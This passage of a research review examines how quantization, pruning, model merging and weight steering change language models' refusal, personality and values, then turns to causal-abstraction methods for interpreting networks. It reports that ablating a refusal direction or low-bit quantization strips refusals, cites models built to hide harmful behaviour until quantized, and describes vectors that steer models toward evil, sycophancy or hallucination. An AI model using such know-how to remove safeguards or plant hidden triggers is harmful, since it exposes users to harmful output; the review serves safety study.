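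*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tested two pruning methods and two quantization methods on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Chhabra and Khalili searched each compressed copy again for the layer and prompt position that yielded the most effective refusal direction. Quantization left the layer and position unchanged in all four copies, and the new directions had cosines of 0.99 or more with the original ones. Pruning changed the layer or the position in four of five copies, and the cosines ranged from 0.34 to 0.90.

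In every compressed model, refusal still depended on a single direction. Removing it made the models comply with more harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is good evidence for the circuits view, since the same kind of mechanism worked in a network that had lost half its weights.

Chhabra and Khalili also argue that the shift in direction explains why pruning damages safety more than quantization does. Their results for Llama 2 do not fit this well. Before pruning, the model failed to refuse 16 per cent of plain harmful requests. Two pruned copies had almost the same cosine with the original direction, 0.35 and 0.34, but the first failed to refuse 17 per cent of these requests and the second 60 per cent. The low cosines are also hard to interpret because they compare directions from different places in the network, and such directions might differ even without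 pruning. The only pruned copy whose direction came from the same place as the original had the highest cosine, 0.90.

Together with Kadadekar's results, this means that refusal can collapse while its direction stays the same, and can survive when the direction appears to change greatly.

The old direction seems to remain useful after pruning. To repair the pruned models, Chhabra and Khalili changed some weights in one layer as follows:

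*W* ← *W* + *α* *r* *r*ᵀ *W*

where *r* is the original model's refusal direction and *α* is 0.01 or 0.02. This slightly amplifies whatever the layer already writes along *r*. It reduced the rate of successful attacks by up to 41 per cent of its previous level, though in a few tests it made no difference or a slight one in the wrong direction. Scores on ability tests barely changed.

### Compressed attention caches

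While a language model writes a reply, its attention layers store numbers for every word processed so far to avoid recomputing them. This cache can take up most of the memory in a long conversation, and many services round its contents to fewer bits. Cache quantization leaves the weights unchanged, so it perturbs only the activations.

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested KV cache quantization on eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They counted how many requests each model refused before compression but answered afterwards. The precision at which refusal collapsed ranged from 6 bits in Qwen2.5-7B to 2 bits in Gemma-2-9B, which lost 0.8 per cent of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8 per cent at 2 bits.

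| Model | Bits | Refusals lost | Refusals lost after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 51.6% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | 46.2% | 2.5% |

Some of these losses were part of a general loss of ability. At 6 bits, Qwen's perplexity had risen 1,803-fold and its score on an instruction-following test had fallen from 69.5 to 16.8 per cent, so it had largely stopped working as a language model. Mistral-7B is a better example of a loss specific to refusal, because it lost 15.2 per cent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3 per cent. At 2 bits, some models both answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones. Yi-1.5-9B went from refusing 2 per cent of safe prompts to refusing 85 per cent, which suggests that it could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless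 ones.

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to where each one carries its refusal signal. Each position in the list of activations is a *channel*, and a few channels vary far more than the rest. Suppose one channel ranges over 100 units, the channel that carries the refusal signal ranges over 2, and both are rounded with the same step size. Four-bit quantization divides the larger range into 15 intervals of about 6.7 units, so the entire refusal signal can round to one number. If each channel has its own step size, the refusal channel's intervals are 0.13 units wide and the signal survives.

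This suggests a test. The researchers quantized the most sensitive layer of each model twice, once with a shared step and once with separate steps, and calculated

reduction = 1 − (refusals lost with separate steps / refusals lost with a shared step)

DeepSeek-7B lost 33 per cent of its refusals with a shared step and about 4 per cent with separate steps, so separate steps cut the loss by 87.5 per cent. Its refusal signal must therefore lie mostly in quiet channels. In Qwen2.5-7B the loss fell by only 54.5 per cent, which Xu and colleagues take to mean that the signal partly overlaps with the loudest channels. They also used the results to choose a repair for each model. Giving small groups of channels their own steps worked well for Gemma, while Qwen needed its first two layers kept at full precision.

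The explanation doesn't always hold. For Llama-3.1-8B the reduction was 70 per cent, yet in one test grouped steps increased the loss of refusals by 46 per cent. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to damage spread over many layers, but they counted only 3 of the model's 32 layers as individually sensitive.

### Does internal geometry explain the failures?

Kadadekar found no link between the refusal direction's geometry and the loss of refusal, whereas Xu and colleagues trace that loss to geometry. One study rounded weights, and the other rounded cached activations. Kadadekar compared the average direction before and after compression, while Xu and colleagues looked at which channels carry the signal and how much rounding error falls along the refusal direction. The error along that direction was 8.2 times as strong in a model where separate steps helped little as in one where they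 helped a lot.

Both results could be correct. A refusal direction is a difference between averages over many prompts, and errors that vary from prompt to prompt partly cancel in an average. Averaging over 100 prompts shrinks independent errors to a tenth of their size on a single prompt. Rounding could therefore push many individual requests below the threshold for refusal while hardly changing the average direction. Kadadekar's comparison also used only 11 quantized copies, too few to detect anything but a strong relationship.

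Researchers could settle this by measuring each request's projection onto the refusal direction in the compressed models that lost refusal, as well as that direction's cosine similarity with the original. If the requests a model stops refusing are the ones whose projections have dropped, geometry explains the failures, and cosine similarity was too coarse to show it. If their projections have not dropped, the failures come from the later layers that respond to the signal.

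### Moral judgement and bias

Refusal is only one stand-in for values, and others respond differently to compression. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad and colleagues measured how much of its general ability and of six kinds of reliability each compressed model kept. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, ethics scores followed ability closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was −0.04 for safety and 0.36 for fairness, which covers stereotypes and other bias. The fairness correlation was not statistically significant.

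Llama-3.1-8B kept its ethics score almost intact at 4 bits, but this may show mainly that its moral knowledge survived. If a model's moral judgements survive whenever its knowledge does, the tests may be measuring whether the model knows what people consider right. A model can keep that knowledge while losing the tendency to act on it.

In the same experiments, whether pruning or quantization harmed safety more depended on the model. When Wanda deleted half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights, the model kept 84 per cent of its knowledge score and only 40 per cent of its reasoning score, but its safety score did not fall. GPTQ preserved nearly all of Llama's knowledge score but cut its safety score to 84 per cent of the original. Qwen2.5-7B kept 77 per cent of its safety score after pruning and 87 per cent after GPTQ. The effect on bias also varied by model, with AWQ lowering Llama's fairness score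 but slightly raising Qwen's.

### Answers that flip

Quantization can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its average accuracy. Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues tested six quantization methods on seven question-answering tasks in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). Accuracy stayed within about 2 per cent of the original, yet up to 13.6 per cent of answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only the method that stored weights in 8 bits and did not quantize activations caused almost no switches.

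They traced the switches to the *margin*, the gap between the probabilities of a model's best and second-best answers. A small error can reverse a choice between 0.41 and 0.39 but not one between 0.90 and 0.05. Right answers tend to have larger margins than wrong ones, which explains why accuracy hardly moves. For example, a model that answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly might have 5 per cent of its right answers become wrong and 12 per cent of its wrong answers become right. It would lose 35 correct answers and gain 36, so its accuracy would barely change even though 71 answers had switched. Adding random noise to the weights had the same effect. In one test on Llama 3 8B, it lowered accuracy in school mathematics from 49.4 to 49.0 per cent and switched 8.2 per cent of the answers.

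The same reasoning should apply to moral judgements. If a model was almost evenly split between two answers to a dilemma, compression can reverse its answer without changing its values much. A real change in values should move many answers in the same direction, including some that the model had been confident about. The 4-bit models that began giving stereotyped answers may have changed in this way, but to be sure we would need their margins and how many answers switched in the other direction.

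This distinction is especially hard to make with refusal tests. If a model already refuses nearly every harmful request, random errors can only lower its refusal rate, so a fall doesn't necessarily mean that compression pushes it towards compliance in particular. Researchers have to test harmless requests as well. If the model begins refusing those, as Yi did, it has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If it refuses fewer requests of both kinds, its threshold for refusing has probably risen.

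None of these compression studies used the method from *Utility Engineering*, which measured stated preferences by having models make thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes. The utilities fitted to those choices show how strong each preference is, so researchers could use the method to check whether compression reverses only weak preferences or some strong ones too.

### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger models generally tolerate compression better. Dutta and colleagues found fewer switched answers in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than in the smaller ones. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (2026) compared models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, but it measured their accuracy and uncertainty, not their values. One method that rounds both weights and activations to 4 bits lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy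 from 47 to 22 per cent and the 70B version's from 72 to 66. Uncertainty often rose abruptly at a threshold, much as refusal drops abruptly when noise pushes a model out of its safety basin.

The evidence on how size affects refusal is thinner and more mixed. With the cache quantized to 4 bits, Mistral-Small-24B was safe, while the 7-billion-parameter Mistral was already losing refusals. But Qwen2.5-72B lost 98.4 per cent of its refusals at 2 bits. R1-1776, with 70 billion parameters, changed its behaviour even at 8 bits. Size seems to protect a model against general damage, but it may not protect a tendency that a small amount of fine-tuning has recently added. None of these studies compressed a model with more than 72 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the results extend to the largest models.

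### Quantization that protects alignment

Ordinary quantization methods try to keep a model's outputs close to the original on average. Alignment training may change the probabilities of only a few words in a given context, such as those that begin a refusal, and an average over all words gives these little weight. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, therefore added a term that refers to the model as it was before alignment training. In simplified form, their method minimizes

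KL(aligned, quantized) − 0.75 × KL(pretrained, quantized)

where KL measures how far apart two models' word probabilities are. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the aligned one and covers the 500 words that the aligned model considers most likely. The second pushes it away from the pretrained model and covers the 500 words on which the aligned and pretrained models differ most. The method needs no examples of harmful requests, only 128 samples of ordinary text.

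The new method's benefit varied by model. The team rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits and used SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test that measures judgements about safety, not refusal. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6 per cent before quantization, 57.5 with the best existing method and 60.1 with the new one. For Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B, the new method improved on the best existing one by less than one point.

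Quantization can even restore refusal that a model lost in fine-tuning. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on data in which up to 20 per cent of the examples were harmful. This made the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests less distinct. The team had trained a simple classifier on each layer of the original model to tell the two apart. They then quantized the fine-tuned model to 8 bits, choosing rounding settings that kept activations on harmless requests close to their previous values and moved activations on harmful requests back to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 37.3 to 7.6 per cent, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than a point.

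This result supports the circuits view more directly than the cosine measurements do, because the team targeted a separation in the activations and refusal returned with that separation. It is also a problem for any version of the weights view that treats all nearby weight settings as equivalent, since two roundings of the same weights can be equally compact and similarly capable yet differ greatly in what the model refuses. Kadadekar also cites work by Egashira and colleagues, who deliberately built models that suppress harmful behaviour at full precision and show it once someone quantizes them.

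## What merging models does to values

Compression shows whether a tendency survives damage to the weights. Merging shows whether people can add a tendency to a model, strengthen it or take it away by arithmetic. The basic operation is

*θ′* = *θ* + *αφ*

where *θ* is the weights of the model that receives the change, *φ* is a task vector and *α* sets its strength. If *φ* is the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, adding it to the base with *α* = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model. A value of 0.5 goes halfway, 2 goes twice as far, and a negative value subtracts the change.

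### Why the models need a common ancestor

The formula makes sense only if weights in the same position play the same role in both models. Take the small network from earlier, *y* = 3*f*(2*x*) + 5*f*(−*x*), where *f* turns negative numbers into zero. The first unit responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones. Suppose fine-tuning raises the first outgoing weight from 3 to 4, which strengthens the response to positive inputs. In a copy with the units swapped, adding the same task vector raises the 5 to 6 and strengthens the response to negative inputs. Averaging the original network with its swapped copy, before adding the task vector, gives 8*f*(0.5*x*), which outputs zero for every negative input, even though the two networks compute the same function.

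Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly avoid this problem because their units keep the roles they acquired in pretraining, as Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain. Their weights also stay close together, which limits the damage that averaging can do:

*L*(average) − ½[*L*(*θ*₁) + *L*(*θ*₂)] ≤ (*K*/8) |*θ*₁ − *θ*₂|²

Here *L* is the loss and *K* is the fastest rate at which its slope can change. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples the limit.

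A common ancestor is not strictly necessary. *Model Merging* (2026) describes methods that reorder one network's units to match another's, after which averaging often works. This counts against the plain weights view, because a task vector carries a trait only in combination with the roles of the units it changes. (Subliminal learning also works best between models that share weights.)

### Personality vectors

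In *Personality Vector* (2025), Sun, Baek and Kim ran the most detailed test of the formula on traits. They fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 dialogues each, one copy for a high and one for a low level of each Big Five trait. They subtracted the original weights from each copy's weights to get ten personality vectors, then added each vector to the original model at 20 strengths, from 0.1 to 2.

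The team measured personality by asking the models the 44 items of a standard questionnaire as interview questions. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5. Its scores correlated at 0.92 with those of human raters on a sample of 400 answers, so it seems to judge personality much as people do. However, personality scores predicted behaviour poorly in the experiments described earlier, so the answers may not be a good guide to how the models behave.

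Each trait's score correlated with the strength of its vector at above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 when the team adjusted selected neurons instead. Strengths above 1 made the trait more extreme than in the fine-tuned model. With the low-agreeableness vector at 1, the model wrote that it was only interested in people who could help it achieve its goal, and at 2 it called the reader a pawn. Its ability to follow instructions stayed about the same throughout.

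The vectors also worked in other descendants of the same Llama model. Adding the high-extraversion vector to a Korean version raised its extraversion score from 3.15 to 4.44, though the low-extraversion vector only reduced it to 3.00. Since the vectors came from English dialogues, they must carry more than particular English phrases. The score of a model trained to role-play Beethoven rose from 2.4 to 3.9. In a version that can process images, the vectors changed how favourably the model described a picture, and human judges found that it tended to favour pictures liked by people with the matching trait.

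Subtracting the vectors worked less well. Removing the high-agreeableness vector lowered the score from 4.24 to 2.60, as expected. Removing the low-agreeableness vector should have raised it, but the score fell to 3.60. The same happened for all five traits. Sun and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the vectors encode direction along each trait. They also report that the models began answering with disclaimers about being an AI without feelings, which suggests that subtraction removed part of the models' ability to talk like a person.

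The geometry of the vectors supports that explanation, because all ten had cosine similarities above 0.3 with one another. If each vector contained only its trait, the high and low versions would point in opposite directions. If they are instead *c* + *t* and *c* − *t*, where *c* is a shared conversational style and *t*, perpendicular to it, is the trait, a cosine of 0.3 means that *c* accounts for 65 per cent of each vector's squared length. Subtracting the low version then adds the trait but also removes the style.

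### Combining five traits

Sun and colleagues had less control over each trait when they added vectors for all five at once. The table gives the average correlation of a trait's intended strength with its questionnaire score and with the wording of a 300-word self-introduction.

| Method | Questionnaire | Self-introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the personality in the prompt | 0.834 | 0.289 |
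| Adding the five vectors | 0.575 | 0.180 |
| Adding them after random dropping | 0.646 | 0.304 |
| Adjusting selected neurons | 0.429 | 0.209 |

Part of the fall from 0.9 to 0.575 may come from the narrower range of strengths, since a narrower range usually lowers a correlation. The team kept each vector's strength at 0.4 or below because the models followed instructions less well once the total passed 2. Prompting did much better on the questionnaire but not on the self-introductions, where every correlation was weak.

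Random dropping sets each change in a task vector to zero with some probability and enlarges the rest to compensate. With a probability of one half, every change either vanishes or doubles:

*φᵢ′* = 0 or 2*φᵢ*

The average stays the same, but the new vector points about 45 degrees away from the old one. This is equivalent to adding noise of the same length as the old vector, yet control over the traits improved.

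The result suggests a good deal of redundancy, since no particular half of the changes was needed, but it does not show that a trait is spread over the whole network. A trait could depend on a tiny share of the weights and still survive. If a trait is the sum of *n* equal contributions, random dropping typically changes the total by a fraction 1/√*n*, which is 50 per cent for four weights but only 0.5 per cent for 40,000. Orgad and colleagues linked roughly 40,000 weights to harmful answers in an 8-billion-parameter model.

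Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to less interference, since after dropping, the two vectors overlap at only a quarter of the weights. Dropping leaves the sum of the vectors unchanged on average, so it could not have raised the average score if scores responded linearly to the weights. If the gain is real, the traits therefore do not simply add.

### Weight arithmetic and steering

Subtracting one personality vector from its opposite should cancel any conversational style they share, because (*c* + *t*) − (*c* − *t*) = 2*t*, where *c* is the shared style and *t* is the trait. Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger use this kind of subtraction in *contrastive weight steering*. They fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, and use the difference between the copies' weights as the vector.

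Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, 2026) compared this method with ordinary task vectors and with steering activations along persona vectors. An AI judge scored each trait from 0 to 100. For each method, the team chose the strongest setting that kept the answers coherent.

| Model and trait | Unedited | Activation steering | Task vector | Contrastive weight steering |
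|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, evil | 0 | 14 | 96 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1, hallucination | 17 | 62 | 95 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1, sycophancy | 4 | 64 | 90 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5, evil | 0 | 9 | 74 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5, hallucination | 11 | 89 | 74 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5, sycophancy | 4 | 90 | 60 | 91 |

Contrastive weight steering matched or beat activation steering in every row, sometimes by a wide margin. It could also seriously damage a model's other abilities, though how much depended on the trait. Adding the hallucination vector cut Llama's score on school mathematics from 77 to 36 per cent, and subtracting it cut the score to 0.3 per cent. Subtracting the evil vector lowered the trait score of a model told to be evil from 95 to 2 and left its mathematics intact.

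The team's own method turns a steering direction into a change in the weights without fine-tuning. In simplified form, it changes a grid of weights *W* as follows:

*W* ← *W* + *α* *s* *q*ᵀ

where *s* is the steering direction and *q* is a list of numbers calculated from *W* and the layer's typical input. For an input *x*, the layer's output then moves along *s* by *α*(*q* · *x*). Activation steering moves every output by the same amount, while this edit moves it by an amount that depends on the input. It raised Llama's evil score to 63, with almost no loss of general knowledge. The boundary between editing weights and steering activations is therefore not sharp. Xu, Wu and colleagues, in *Why Steering Works*, go further and treat both as dynamic updates to the weights.

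It is harder to say how far such edits generalize. Perin and colleagues tried their edits to Llama on tests unlike the questions they had used to build the edits. Eleven of 12 scores moved in the expected direction, mostly by a few points. On a test of moral judgement, adding the evil edit lowered the score from 50.1 to 45.7, and subtracting it raised the score to 55.5. These tests measure something closer to values than the trait questions do, and the effects look much smaller than on those questions, although the scales differ. The team did not run the other methods on these tests, so the results don't show whether weight edits generalize further than activation steering.

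### Merging safe and unsafe models

In 2024 Hasan Hammoud and colleagues reported that popular merging methods can pass on a parent model's misalignment along with its skills. Later work used merging to restore safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) found that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning on a new task recovered some of the safety lost during fine-tuning. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) reported that adding the weight changes from alignment training made medical and financial versions of Llama 3 safer.

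The effect of merging depends on which parent model had alignment training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged each of two chat models with its pretrained version. The merged models' scores for avoiding toxic text fell to about the level of the pretrained models, while their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed.

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested broad misalignment directly. They merged low-rank corrections from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice with corrections from a second model. The second model had learned either risky financial advice, which also made it misaligned, or a harmless task. The table shows how much broad misalignment remained, as a percentage of the parents' weighted average rate when both were misaligned, and of the original misaligned model's rate when the second was harmless.

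| Partner's share of the mix | Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | Qwen2.5-14B, harmless partner | Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 20% | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 0% |

Merging models trained on two kinds of bad advice reinforced the same broad tendency, which fits the shared direction that other researchers found in the activations. When a misaligned model was merged with a harmless one, misalignment fell much faster than the misaligned model's share of the weights. An equal mix kept half of the harmful change to the weights but almost none of the misaligned behaviour.

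The narrow behaviour lasted longer than the broad misalignment. When the harmless partner made up 40 per cent of the mix, the Qwen model kept 37 per cent of its bad medical advice but only 10 per cent of its broad misalignment. Across four misaligned models, the narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the broad behaviour survived significantly better in none. A developer who merges a suspect model and tests it only for broad misalignment could therefore miss bad advice on the subject the model was trained on.

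This seems to contradict the experiment by Soligo and colleagues, in which noise harmed narrow misalignment more than general misalignment, but the two experiments made different comparisons. Soligo and colleagues compared two models, one of which had learned to confine its bad advice to medicine, while Zhou and Rodolà compared two behaviours of a single model. Li, Dai and colleagues had found that such a model answers more harmfully the closer a prompt is to its training data. If medical questions trigger this tendency most strongly, weakening it will first remove bad answers on subjects far from medicine, so a broad tendency can become narrow before it disappears.

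Merging also failed to reproduce an ability that came from training on two tasks together. Zhou and Rodolà studied models that answer questions about another model's activations. When the other model was concealing a word, a model trained on both tasks could name it 23.7 per cent of the time. Models trained on either task alone managed at most 9.5 per cent, and no merge of the two exceeded 12.6 per cent. In Qwen3-8B, the best weighted sum of the two task vectors accounted for only 37 per cent of the squared length of the jointly trained model's task vector. The study tested an ability rather than a value, but a value that depends on several kinds of training together might be just as hard to produce by merging.

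### Behaviour between the parents, information beyond them

Merging can affect a model's internals differently from its behaviour. In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) used five methods to merge a Qwen2.5 chat model with 7 billion parameters and versions of the same model adapted for mathematics or programming. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the merged models usually scored between their parent models. But probes trained to read grammatical facts from each model's last layer often did better on the merged models than on either parent, especially for the structure of words and sentences.

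The two measures ranked the models differently. Even the kinds of grammatical information most closely related to test scores correlated with them at only 0.14 to 0.33. This makes it harder to infer a merged model's behaviour from its internals, or the reverse. It doesn't refute the circuits view, because the network may not use the information a probe can read. The experiment also measured linguistic knowledge, so it doesn't show that a merged model represents honesty better than its parents do.

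Sigrist and Waldis's worst results came from two methods meant to reduce interference, one of which uses random dropping. Zhou and Rodolà also found such methods the most destructive. So the redundancy in personality vectors may not extend to abilities that need many exact steps.

### Whether traits really add

Over a short enough distance, almost any smooth quantity appears to add. If *V* is a trait score and ∇*V* lists its sensitivity to each weight, then for small changes

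*V*(*θ* + *αφ*₁ + *βφ*₂) ≈ *V*(*θ*) + *α* ∇*V* · *φ*₁ + *β* ∇*V* · *φ*₂

A trait can add and scale near one base model even if it is thoroughly entangled with everything else in the network. This linear behavior may be only a local approximation, and the trait's vector need not be a separate part of the model.

The correlation above 0.9 in the personality experiment doesn't rule this out. A score that jumped once, halfway through 20 equal steps, would have a correlation of 0.87 with the step number. Broad misalignment clearly did not fall in a straight line, and the five personality traits interfered with one another.

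Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, measured how local the approximation is, mainly in image-recognition models. They used the formula's logic to predict how adding a fifth of one task's vector would change the outputs of a model fine-tuned for another task. The predicted and actual changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with sensitivities calculated at the model receiving the vector, and 0.12 with sensitivities calculated at the shared pretrained model. Most of this difference arose within the first 50 steps of fine-tuning. In their small tests on language models, the pretrained model's sensitivities predicted the changes better, but still weakly.

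The same vector can therefore have different effects in two models with the same ancestor. This is a problem for the idea that the vector itself is the trait, and is closer to what the circuits view predicts. Merging still gives the weights view its best practical support, because people can install a trait in a model by adding a vector to its weights. Sun and colleagues found that the activations of their fine-tuned models closely resembled those of the original model when it was told to have the same personality (cosine similarity above 0.90 in every layer). They suggest that the vectors bring out representations the base model already has.

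On the behavioural view, a questionnaire covers too few situations to establish that a merged model has a value. A defender of causal emergence can point out that the high-extraversion vector raised extraversion scores in English, Korean and Chinese models whose weights differ. That is a kind of stability, but the cause could simply be the vector the researchers added to all three. To show that a higher-level state caused the increase, the researchers would have to measure whether the vector moves each model's activations along that model's own extraversion direction, and whether blocking that movement stops the score from rising.

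## Whether a network has one correct higher-level description

Even if researchers traced the merged models' answers to a direction for extraversion, another higher-level description might account for those answers equally well. Anyone claiming that a model's values belong to "the" higher level would then need to specify which description they mean.

A model that declines every harmful request in a test might be declining requests that would hurt someone, or it might be declining requests about forbidden subjects. These descriptions ascribe different values to the model, but if every harmful request in the test is about a forbidden subject, its replies are consistent with both. Evidence from inside the network might distinguish them.

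### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general form of the theory of causal abstraction, the most developed account of when a high-level description fits a network's internals. The theory is a way to check whether a description of the causal relations at a level is accurate, whereas effective information measures how strong those relations are.

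The theory starts with a high-level causal model, a few variables with rules for how each depends on the others. A map then translates the network's activations into values of those variables. The description fits if two procedures always give the same result. In one, a researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the outcome. In the other, the researcher translates the intervention and carries it out in the high-level model:

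*τ*(run(*L*, *i*)) = run(*H*, *ω*(*i*))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the high-level model and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function *τ* translates states, and *ω* translates interventions.

Consider a high-level model with two variables, Harmful and Refuse, and the rule that Refuse is "yes" exactly when Harmful is "yes". The network has two hidden units, *a* and *b*. Both are 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and the network refuses if *a* + *b* is above 0.5. We map unit *a* alone to Harmful, with 1 meaning "yes" and 0 meaning "no". This description is correct for every request as long as nobody intervenes on the network.

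We give the network a harmless request, so both units are 0, and then set *a* to 1. The sum is now 1 and the network refuses. In the high-level model, setting Harmful to "yes" also leads to refusal, so this intervention passes the test.

Next we give the network a harmful request, which makes both units 1, and then set *a* to 0. Unit *b* is still 1 and the network still refuses. But in the high-level model, setting Harmful to "no" leads to an answer, so the model doesn't match the network under this intervention.

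The description fails because *b* acts as a backup. We can repair it with a map that reads Harmful as "yes" when both units are 1 and "no" when both are 0. An intervention on Harmful then has to set both units, and the two procedures always agree. The map can leave mixed cases undefined because no real request produces them.

Researchers usually run the test with *interchange interventions*, which copy activations from a run on one request into a run on another. *Interchange intervention accuracy* measures how often the network and the high-level model give the same output after these interventions. If harmful and harmless requests are equally common in both runs, the one-unit map scores 75 per cent and the two-unit map 100 per cent.

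In a real network, one concept usually involves many units, and one unit contributes to many concepts. Researchers therefore often train a map that rotates the activations into new coordinates and reads a variable from one or a few of them. Finding a direction by contrasting activations is a simpler way to choose such a coordinate.

### Many descriptions of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether tests of this kind single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

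They ran each circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then interpreted these circuits by assigning logical operations, such as "and" or "or", to the units. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

The team also tried the reverse, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that matched them. (A program can compute exclusive or, for example, as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".) Both candidates fitted with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 ways.

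As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations. Language models are much larger than these networks but also perform many more tasks, so it is unclear which effect would dominate. The team still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that recognizes handwritten digits.

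Many of these explanations differ only in where a step happens, which matters little for values. The toy model above has the same values whether unit *a* or unit *b* registers harm. It is more worrying that different algorithms fitted the same network, because checking whether a request would hurt someone and checking whether it is about a forbidden subject are different algorithms for deciding what to refuse.

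### Unrestricted maps fit almost anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved more generally that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that the activations in every layer still identify the input exactly and that, for every possible output, each layer has some setting that produces it. The network also needs enough units for the algorithm's steps, and the possible inputs must be countable, as texts are.

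The theorem holds because a flexible enough map can determine the algorithm's output by itself. It can recover the input from the activations, look up what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and produce activations that make the network give that output. Such a map resembles Block's conversation machine, and we learn very little about the network from its success.

The team then trained flexible maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another by supplying the recipient's name. The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. The maps reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy even in untrained models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which could not do the task.

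A network with random weights has no values. If researchers can use a flexible map to find an algorithm in such a network, then using the same kind of map to find the rule "harmful leads to refuse" in a chatbot would not show that the chatbot avoids harm.

### Restricting the maps

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. When Sutter and colleagues used linear maps on the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while their most flexible map was almost perfectly accurate from the start. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps we allow. They knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, but small networks trained to repeat sequences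 do use non-linear representations. Allowing only linear maps could therefore miss representations that a network actually uses.

Linear maps can also mislead by joining two unrelated directions, one that encodes a fact about the input and one that steers the output, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They tested an absurd rule of grammar, that a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one.

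A small example shows how such a rule can seem to work. Suppose a sentence about a man has activations (−1, −0.5) and one about a woman has (1, −0.5). The first number encodes gender. The second controls the verb, which is plural if the number is above zero, so both sentences get a singular verb. If we replace the component of the man's activations along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the same component of the woman's, the man's activations move by (1, 1) to (0, 0.5). The verb becomes plural, so gender seems to control the verb, although the network never uses gender to choose it.

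The researchers found directions of this kind in Pythia-1B using linear maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a direction that seemed to represent whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers, and intervening along it changed the sums as expected. But removing the two dimensions that the map had used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This suggests that the model hardly needed them, although the paper acknowledges that a backup mechanism could have hidden the damage. The direction that separated the inputs was also at right angles to the one that steered the output, which is further evidence that the model did not rely on those dimensions. For a grammar rule that the model does follow, the two directions could line up.

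The same mistake seems possible with refusal. Models can represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions, so a map that joined the two could suggest that a model refuses because it recognizes harm when it refuses for another reason.

### New inputs and different purposes

Another reply is to require a description to hold on inputs that weren't used to find it. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with another set. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general step in the model's computation.

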